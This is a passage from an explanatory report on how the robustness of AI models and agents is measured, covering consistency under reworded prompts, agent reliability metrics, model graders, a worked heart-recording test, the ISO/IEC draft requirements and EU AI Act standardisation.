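The noise can be large for agents. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran one agent, Sonnet, five times on each of 87 tasks. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. Its score varied between runs on 25.3% of the tasks, but on 46.0% in a separate set of runs on 50 of the same tasks. The rate of variation in one set of runs may therefore be a poor baseline for another.

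### Four scores for several versions

In this invented example, two models answer 100 questions, each in an original version and three rewordings.

| Measure | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, version by version | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 84, 80, 78, 70 |
| Performance drop rate (average loss from the original, relative to it) | 0% | 9.5% |
| Spread (standard deviation across versions) | 0 | 5.1 |
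| Worst version | 80 | 70 |
| Right in every version | 50 | 68 |

M looks better on the first three measures because it gets the same number of questions right in every version. But it gets half of the questions wrong in at least one version. Of the questions each model gets right in the original wording, N also gets 81% right in all the other versions, compared with 63% for M. The all-versions score is the most useful of the four for someone who needs a question answered correctly however a customer phrases it. The worst-version score is more useful for a developer who has to choose one prompt template and keep it.

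Like contrast consistency, both scores can fall but not rise as the tester adds versions. Their names are easy to confuse. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines "WorstSucc" as the average of each task's worst outcome, which is the all-versions score. For M it would be 50%, not 80%.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) measures spread as a standard deviation, as in the table, and also reports the average rank correlation between model rankings under different templates. The rank correlation matters more to someone who only wants to know which model is best.

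Romanou and colleagues instead split the variance in correctness into a prompt part and an item part. If a model gets question *i* right in a share *aᵢ* of prompt versions, the prompt part is the average of *aᵢ*(1 − *aᵢ*), and the item part is the variance of *aᵢ* across questions. Their brittleness score, the prompt part divided by the total, was roughly half for most open-weight models and above a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each prompt once, so the prompt part includes random variation, and they treat it as an upper bound on the prompt's effect.

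This score depends heavily on accuracy. Suppose a model answers 20 of 1,000 questions correctly in half of their versions. If it always gets the other 980 right, its brittleness is 51%. If it always gets 500 of those right and 480 wrong, its brittleness is 2%, although the same number of questions are unstable. Romanou and colleagues partly recognise this when they attribute high brittleness on some benchmarks to models having nearly mastered them.

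### What current models do

Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 that changes in capitalization, spacing or separators could significantly affect a model's performance. Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-Symbolic in 2024. Its variants of a mathematics problem have different correct answers, so testers have to compare accuracy across the variants and can't use a flip rate.

*Brittlebench* tests more recent models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each group of perturbations, the table gives the largest drop that any of them caused, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

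| Model | Typing errors and other word-level changes | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models, both from 2025, handle stray characters far better than the small Llama model. They don't have the same advantage with word-level changes, where GPT-5 loses as much as Llama. Lost information can explain little of this, given the 99.8% result in the check on meaning. But these are worst-case figures within each group, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. For Claude, step-by-step reasoning reduced the average drop under three word-level changes only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

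The low figures for paraphrases are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and, as Romanou and colleagues point out, its standardised wording may have made the questions easier. A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though models that are nearly tied can swap places when only a few answers change.

### Does robustness come with accuracy?

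In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that tests on difficult tasks give a one-sided picture of robustness. In their view, a model becomes robust on a task once it masters it, so researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

In one study, nine open-weight models answered 100 questions from each of six data sets, ranging from the sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) to graduate-level science (GPQA). Each question came in 24 versions, one for each combination of two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three noise settings and two temperatures. The main measure is the share of questions on which a model's 24 answers all agree, whether or not they are correct.

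Accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in this share, and the fitted line had a slope of 1.05. On IMDb, every model had an accuracy of 95–97% and gave the same answer in all versions for 81–94% of the reviews. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare this with a baseline in which each answer is right with a probability equal to the model's accuracy. For a model with 97% accuracy, the baseline is 0.97²⁴, or 48%. They conclude that the models are much more consistent than high accuracy would make them by chance.

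Accuracy near 100% guarantees some consistency. At 99% accuracy, 2,400 answers contain only 24 errors, so at least 76 of the 100 questions are answered correctly every time. At 97%, the guaranteed minimum falls to 28, so high accuracy alone does not explain the IMDb result.

The baseline, however, treats every question as equally hard. A model might instead always answer some questions correctly and pick randomly on the rest in every run, whatever the wording. On yes-or-no questions, a model that always answers 94% correctly and picks randomly on the other 6% has 97% accuracy and about 94% consistency, since 24 random picks almost never all agree. On questions with four options, a model that always answers 27% correctly has 45% accuracy and about 27% consistency. Consistency rises with accuracy and far exceeds the baseline, even though the wording has no effect on the model. The main correlation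 could therefore arise because some questions are easier than others.

The study collected one answer per question and version, so it can't separate the effect of rewording from randomness, and mixing two temperatures makes this harder. Running one version 24 times would have provided the missing control.

Some of the paper's results are also evidence against measuring robustness less. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differ by one point in accuracy, but the larger model is consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. The paper also draws on ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, where robustness is 1 minus the range of a model's scores on each question, averaged over the questions. On ToRR's financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest performance of 14 models, 4%, and the highest robustness, 0.63, because a model that fails a question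 every time counts as robust on it. High accuracy is a reasonable sign that a model is consistent on the same task, but it is not a substitute for measuring consistency.

### Measures for agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only the 26 tasks that earlier researchers had verified. They define robustness as the share of its accuracy that an agent retains when conditions change, capped at 1. They calculate it separately for paraphrased instructions, altered data and tool formats, and tool faults. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public scoreboard, robustness to paraphrases ranges from 0.76 to 0.96. Most agents score above 0.9 for altered formats and for tool faults.

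Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents handle real technical failures well but remain vulnerable to rewording. The evidence on technical failures is weaker than this conclusion suggests because the test was mild. Their program introduces a fault in 20% of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode, the program itself then retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent would see a failure in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

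An agent can also have a high ratio despite poor accuracy. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a ratio of 1.000 for paraphrases and 79.5% accuracy, while its *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists the same ratio with 20.5% accuracy. Its *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 60.3% accuracy and a ratio of 0.872, which amounts to a loss of 7.7 percentage points, or the equivalent of two of the 26 tasks.

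Capping the ratio at 1 biases the average score downward, because results that exceed 1 by chance are recorded as 1. If the ratio varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1 (an invented figure), a perfectly robust agent would score about 0.96 on average.

Across the 15 agents on the scoreboard, accuracy and robustness to paraphrases correlate at only 0.12. Rabanser and colleagues also found no systematic relationship between robustness and the difficulty of GAIA's tasks. Differences in the measures could explain why these results appear to contradict those of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues. Agreement across 24 versions rises almost automatically as questions become easier, while a ratio of two accuracies does not. Noise in the ratios would also weaken any correlation.

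Outcome consistency measures how much an agent's success on the same task varies between runs. If the agent succeeds in a share *p̂* of runs, its score for that task is (2*p̂* − 1)², and these scores are averaged over tasks. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one with a 60% chance of success on every task scores about 0.04 over many runs. Rabanser and colleagues use this contrast to answer the objection that reliability is just capability. Both agents have the same average success rate, but the first agent's failures are predictable, so a company can send those tasks to a person.

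Outcome consistency on the scoreboard ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The project's earlier announcement, *New Paper*, gave a range of 30% to 75%, but it used a faulty formula that scored every task with mixed results as zero. The corrected formula overstates consistency when there are few runs. With five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

Another common measure, pass^k, estimates the chance that *k* runs all succeed. With *c* successes in *n* runs, it is the number of ways to choose *k* of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of all the runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 runs, for which pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. If the true success rate were 80%, the chance of 8 successes in 8 runs would be 0.8⁸, or 17%. The estimate is very unstable with so few runs, because 7 successes would give zero, 9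 would give 20% and 10 would give 100%.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares two settings of an agent by applying McNemar's test to tasks solved in every run under only one of the settings. It also applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the number of successes per task, which can also detect an improvement from one success in five runs to four. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests repeated runs, reworded instructions and tool faults separately, because an agent can perform consistently under ideal conditions and still fail when a user rephrases a request.

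### When the grader is a model

Grading free text often requires understanding it, so the grader is often another language model. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether agents broke rules, such as by refunding the wrong amount, and list this use of a model as a limitation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the ranking of agents can vary with the judge.

Suppose a grader rejects a share *e* of right answers and accepts a share *f* of wrong ones. For a true accuracy *a*, the measured accuracy is

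*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

If *e* and *f* are the same for clean and perturbed prompts, the measured drop is the true drop times (1 − *e* − *f*). With both at 5%, a 10-point drop appears as 9 points, which is tolerable. The results are more misleading when the grader's error rate changes with the perturbation. If a reworded prompt changes how the model formats its answers, and *e* rises from 5% to 10% as a result, a model that is right 80% of the time in both conditions appears to lose 4 points.

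Grading errors distort all-versions scores more. If a grader independently rejects 5% of right answers, a model that answers all 24 versions of every question correctly would get full marks on only 0.95²⁴, or 29%, of the questions.

Messing found that grades also depend on how the grader's instructions are worded. RewardBench, one of the six data sets that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used, tests models as judges of other models' answers. Noise in the prompt, such as tabs in place of spaces, accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in correctness there and 0.1% or less on the other five. Both effects are small on average, but verdicts that change in opposite directions can cancel out. A tester can measure these changes by keeping the answers fixed, rewording the grading instructions, and comparing the share of verdicts that change with the share that changes between two identical runs. People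 should also mark a sample of answers from both the clean and the perturbed condition, because only human marking shows whether the grader's error rate differs between them.

Fixed answer keys can be wrong too. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, accuracy rose in every case, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. This result is plausible because a wrong key stays the same across runs and wordings of a task.

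## How are measures and pass marks chosen, and what do standards require?

To judge whether a network is robust enough, testers must decide how large a drop in performance is acceptable. They should decide this before the test, and the decision depends on several earlier ones, as an invented example shows. A portable recorder takes a 30-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the electrical activity of a patient's heart. A network checks whether the trace shows atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, and a doctor looks only at the traces it flags.

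### One assessment from start to finish

The developer first defines the domain of use: adults sitting still, one type of electrode, and European clinics, where the mains frequency is 50 hertz. It excludes children and patients with pacemakers.

Power cables add a hum to the trace, and small arm movements make it wander. To choose severities, the developer measures both disturbances in 500 ordinary clinic recordings and tests at the level that 99% of the recordings stay below. Neither disturbance changes the patient's heart rhythm, so the right answer stays the same. Two cardiologists read a sample of disturbed traces to check that the rhythm is still visible.

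Recall is the main measure, because a patient whom the network misses gets no treatment. A network that flagged everyone would have perfect recall, so the developer also measures specificity. In some other applications, precision matters more than recall. *Lost in Vagueness* gives the example of a filter that selects harmless videos for children, where rejecting some harmless videos is better than showing a harmful one.

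The doctors set the pass mark by counting patients. If the clinics record 20,000 people a year and 400 of them have fibrillation, each percentage point of recall is four patients. The doctors accept at most 16 extra missed patients a year, even if noise affected every recording, so they allow recall to drop by at most 4 points. They allow specificity to drop by up to 5 points. They also require a clean recall of at least 90%, because a network that was poor from the start could pass a limit on the drop alone.

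If the true drop is 1 point and about 5% of answers switch between right and wrong, the formula for non-inferiority testing gives about 340 traces with fibrillation for an 80% chance of passing. The developer collects 400, plus 1,600 traces without fibrillation, each from a different person and none from the training data. A program then adds real recorded hum and movement to every trace. These are the results for the 400 patients with fibrillation.

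| Condition | Recall | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop (points) | 95% upper bound on drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.0% | – | – | – | – |
| Hum | 93.0% | 12 | 4 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Movement | 91.5% | 20 | 6 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| Hum and movement | 85.0% | 44 | 4 | 10.0 | 12.7 |

The network passes under hum. Under movement, the measured drop is below 4 points but its upper bound is not, so the result is inconclusive. If the true drop is 3.5 points, showing that it is below 4 would take almost 16,000 traces with fibrillation, and improving the network would probably take less work. The network clearly fails when both disturbances are present. Its drop is then nearly twice the sum of the separate drops, so testing hum and movement only separately would have missed the worst problem.

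The developer can retrain the network or add a check that asks the nurse to repeat a noisy recording. ISO/IEC recognises the second approach in the 2025 draft, where robustness can come from detecting a disturbance and handing control to an operator. The tester then has to measure how many noisy traces the check catches and how many clean ones it rejects, because a check could prevent every wrong answer by rejecting every trace. Each new attempt needs new test traces, because the developer now knows which of the old ones caused problems.

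The report should let another tester repeat the work. It should give the network version, the domain, the noise levels and the reasons for them, and the limits and the date the doctors set them. It should give the counts in the table as well as the drops, because the upper bounds depend on how many answers changed in each direction.

### Requirements over a system's life

The December 2025 ISO/IEC draft covers the same steps and also the period after the system goes into use. National standards bodies voted and commented on it in an enquiry that closed on 28 April 2026. In June 2026 ISO/IEC still listed the document as under development. ISO and IEC may have published it since, and the final wording may differ from the draft described here.

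In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under the draft, an organisation shall record its robustness objectives and measures at the start, identify the risks to robustness, and set and justify thresholds. It should also describe the type, variability and intensity of each perturbation. An organisation that can't yet set a threshold shall do so during development, taking a baseline measurement into account. Setting the threshold later is practical, but a developer who has already seen the network lose 10 points under noise may find reasons to permit a loss of 12.

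The draft requires the organisation to test each perturbation separately where possible during verification, and also to test "meaningful combinations" of them. The word "meaningful" matters because the number of combinations grows quickly. With five perturbations, each either absent or at one of three severities, there are 4⁵ − 1 = 1,023 disturbed conditions, and only 15 of them involve a single perturbation. The draft gives no method for choosing which of the other conditions to test. Perturbations that often occur together, such as hum and movement in a busy clinic, are the obvious ones to combine first.

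Once the system is in use, the organisation must regularly collect data that represent its actual use and test the system against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. This is hard for the heart recorder because doctors look only at flagged traces, so missed patients would never appear in the clinic's own records. Someone also has to read a random sample of the unflagged traces.

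If a network keeps learning during use, the organisation shall test each updated version on both the new data and the old. Otherwise, an update to a medical network, for example, could improve performance on this year's patients but worsen it on last year's without anyone noticing. When the organisation later re-evaluates the network, it shall repeat the original tests and document how the network and the domain have changed.

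### Data that suit the method

The method determines what data the tester needs. ISO/IEC suggests set-level contrasts for measuring performance drops. For direct tests of the response to a perturbation, it suggests instance-level contrasts or a single ordinary set that a program alters. Testers can find abnormal data in existing collections, create them, or transform normal data, but ISO/IEC requires them to document and justify how they did it. They may also report results for separate parts of the domain, but they are required to justify the division, since a convenient one could hide poor performance in one part.

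The choice also depends on the required behaviour. Besides stability and sensitivity, the draft covers reachability, which is whether a system controlled by a network can enter a given set of states, such as a robot driving into a wall. Because each output affects the next input, the tester has to run whole sequences rather than separate inputs. According to the draft, sampling may miss some sequences that lead to the dangerous state.

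Two of the suggested methods, cross-validation and the bootstrap, test the training method rather than the particular network the clinic will use. In cross-validation, a developer trains the network several times, each time leaving out a different part of the data for testing. In the draft's version of the bootstrap, the developer retrains the network on resampled data, whereas the bootstrap for RMSE and AUC resamples only the test results. ISO/IEC treats low variation between the trained networks as a sign of robustness, because it shows that the training method does not depend much on which examples it gets. But if all the data are free of hum, cross-validation will not test how any of the networks perform on recordings with hum.

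### The decision rules

The draft requires the organisation to set two thresholds in advance, one for performance drops and one for failure rates in direct tests, based on the task, domain, context and good practice. When performance drops are measured, a system counts as robust "if the measured performance drop is lower than that threshold". In direct tests, it counts as robust "if the measured failure rate is lower than that threshold".

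Both rules compare a measured value with a threshold without specifying how to account for sampling error. The heart network would pass under movement because its measured drop is 3.5 points and the limit is 4, although its true drop could easily be 5. The draft's rule for failure probabilities doesn't specify this either, even though it cites the test by Tit and colleagues, which controls sampling error. The draft is looser here than the 2021 report, which includes a statistical test in the decision.

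An organisation can fill the gap without breaking the rule by setting a stricter limit on the measured drop. With 400 patients, and about 4% of answers switching between right and wrong, a limit of 2.3 points keeps the upper bound just below 4 points. The limit would have to be lower for a smaller test or a network whose answers switch more often.

The rule for drops also sets no minimum performance level, so an organisation has to add one, as the heart recorder's developer did for clean recall.

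### The EU AI Act

ISO/IEC standards are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act makes robustness a legal requirement for high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education and law enforcement. *Lost in Vagueness* summarises Article 15 as requiring these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a system keeps learning after it goes on the market, its provider must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later training.

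The article contains no measures or thresholds. Recital 75, an explanatory passage of the Act, describes one remedy more concretely. A system may need a way to interrupt its operation safely when it leaves certain limits. The check that prompts the nurse for a new recording is a limited form of this.

The AI Act leaves the details to harmonised standards. Providers don't have to follow them, but the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that systems developed in accordance with them get a legal presumption of conformity. That presumption applies only once the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to the standard. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews whether each standard accurately reflects the law. A company that passed every test in the ISO/IEC draft would therefore have useful evidence for a regulator,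 but no presumption of conformity.

Duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force six days earlier. The National Law Review reports that the amendment moved the start for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations. The heart recorder would probably fall under the later date.

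### A European standard on robustness

CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, are behind schedule in drafting the standards for the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

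The expected document for robustness was prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*, a listing by the Serbian standards body ISS, gives the draft's title as "Accuracy and robustness" and the end of its comment period as 6 January 2026. But StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists the same number under the title "Transparency". One listing by DIN, the German standards body, still has the old title, but its description covers only transparency.

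Robustness appears to have moved to a separate part, judging by the titles and dates in DIN's listings, which don't explain the change. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a project called "Part 5: Robustness", with the planned number DIN EN 18229-5 and a start date of 4 August 2026. Part 4, on accuracy, has the same start date.

Work on the robustness part began in August, so it is unlikely to be ready by the end of 2026, even if it reuses text from the earlier draft. Part 1, on logging, went out for enquiry on 28 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives its publication date as 30 May 2027. If the robustness part takes as long from enquiry to publication, providers of stand-alone systems may have little time to use it before December 2027.

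### Guidance from Spain

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), offers a guide to robustness, which is not legally binding, for use until harmonised standards exist. The guide names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing robustness, but the new numbering seems to have made that reference outdated.

One of its examples is a system that classifies complaints as true or false. The tester selects equal numbers of each, then makes new versions of every complaint by changing 5% of the words at random, using a broad list of Spanish words. The classification should stay the same, so that a single keyword cannot decide whether anyone takes a complaint seriously.

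The weakness of this test is that it changes words at random. In a complaint of 200 words, ten would change. If one of them is "not", or the name of the stolen object, the new version may contradict itself, and a different classification could be justified. People should therefore read a sample of the altered complaints. AESIA regards rejecting a true complaint as the more serious mistake, so the tester should report the share of true complaints whose classification changes from "true" to "false" separately from changes in the other direction.

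The AESIA guide and the ISO/IEC draft use "stability" differently. In the guide, a stable output can change in a controlled way, which is closer to what the draft calls sensitivity. A provider who claims stability should state which definition applies.

### How specific should a standard be?

*Lost in Vagueness* (November 2025) argues that general standards leave providers too much to interpret. The relevant perturbations depend on the use, the data and the type of model, and without guidance, a provider may choose tests arbitrarily or comply only superficially. The paper proposes keeping general standards for principles and terms, and adding standards for each field that list the relevant perturbations. A public collection of recommended methods would be easier to update than the standards.

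As evidence, it compares two studies of networks that detect disease in medical images. One group tested a kidney cancer network with six kinds of adversarial attack. The other trained a tuberculosis network on chest X-rays from China and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both groups compared their network's AUC before and after the change in images.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that different uses need different tests. The kidney network also moved from an American cancer archive to a German university, so a change of source mattered there too. The two groups may have chosen different tests because they wanted to study different things. That possibility supports the worry about arbitrary choice, because two companies with similar products could each pick the test that suits them.

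The Joint Research Centre wants a small number of requirements that apply across sectors, with additions for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. *Lost in Vagueness* accepts that such general standards are more efficient to develop and maintain. Detailed standards also become outdated quickly, and the paper notes that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. But the Joint Research Centre also expects the general requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough for particular uses, which *Lost in Vagueness* considers hardly feasible. It points out that the Commission's formal request to the standards bodies explicitly allows specifications for particular fields. The paper asks for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on applying them.

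The ISO/IEC draft, dated a month after the paper, addresses part of the criticism. It would require providers to define the domain, justify their thresholds and test combinations of perturbations. But providers would still choose the thresholds themselves. One maker of heart recorders could permit a drop of 4 points and another a drop of 12, and both could comply if they documented their reasons.

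Some of this freedom is unavoidable, because only people who know heart recordings can decide how much hum is realistic and how many missed patients are tolerable. But sampling error is calculated the same way for heart recordings, concrete and complaints, so even a very general standard could require an upper bound on the drop.

### Measures by purpose

The table assumes that the tester also reports performance on clean data.

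| Purpose | Measure | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a network for known changed conditions | Performance under those conditions | Labelled data from those conditions |
| Find out how numerical predictions go wrong | RMSE, mean error and maximum error | True values |
| Count missed cases and false alarms | Recall and specificity at a fixed threshold | Labelled data with enough positives |
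| Tell a misplaced threshold from poorer ranking | AUC, alongside recall and specificity | Labelled data and the network's scores |
| Check that answers stay the same | Flip rate | Pairs with the same true answer; no labels |
| Check that answers change when they should | Contrast consistency | Labelled originals and edited versions |
| Survey many disturbances | Error for each type and severity, plus the worst setting | Perturbed copies of a labelled set |
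| Judge whether a training method adds robustness | Effective robustness and accuracy on changed data | Results for many ordinary networks |
| Estimate rare random failures | Failure probability | A realistic noise model and special sampling |
| Test resistance to an attacker | Adversarial accuracy | Several strong searches and a fixed limit |
| Check a language model under rewording | Share of questions right in every version | Checked rewordings and repeated runs |
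| Show that a loss is within a limit | Upper confidence bound on the drop | A limit set in advance and enough independent inputs |
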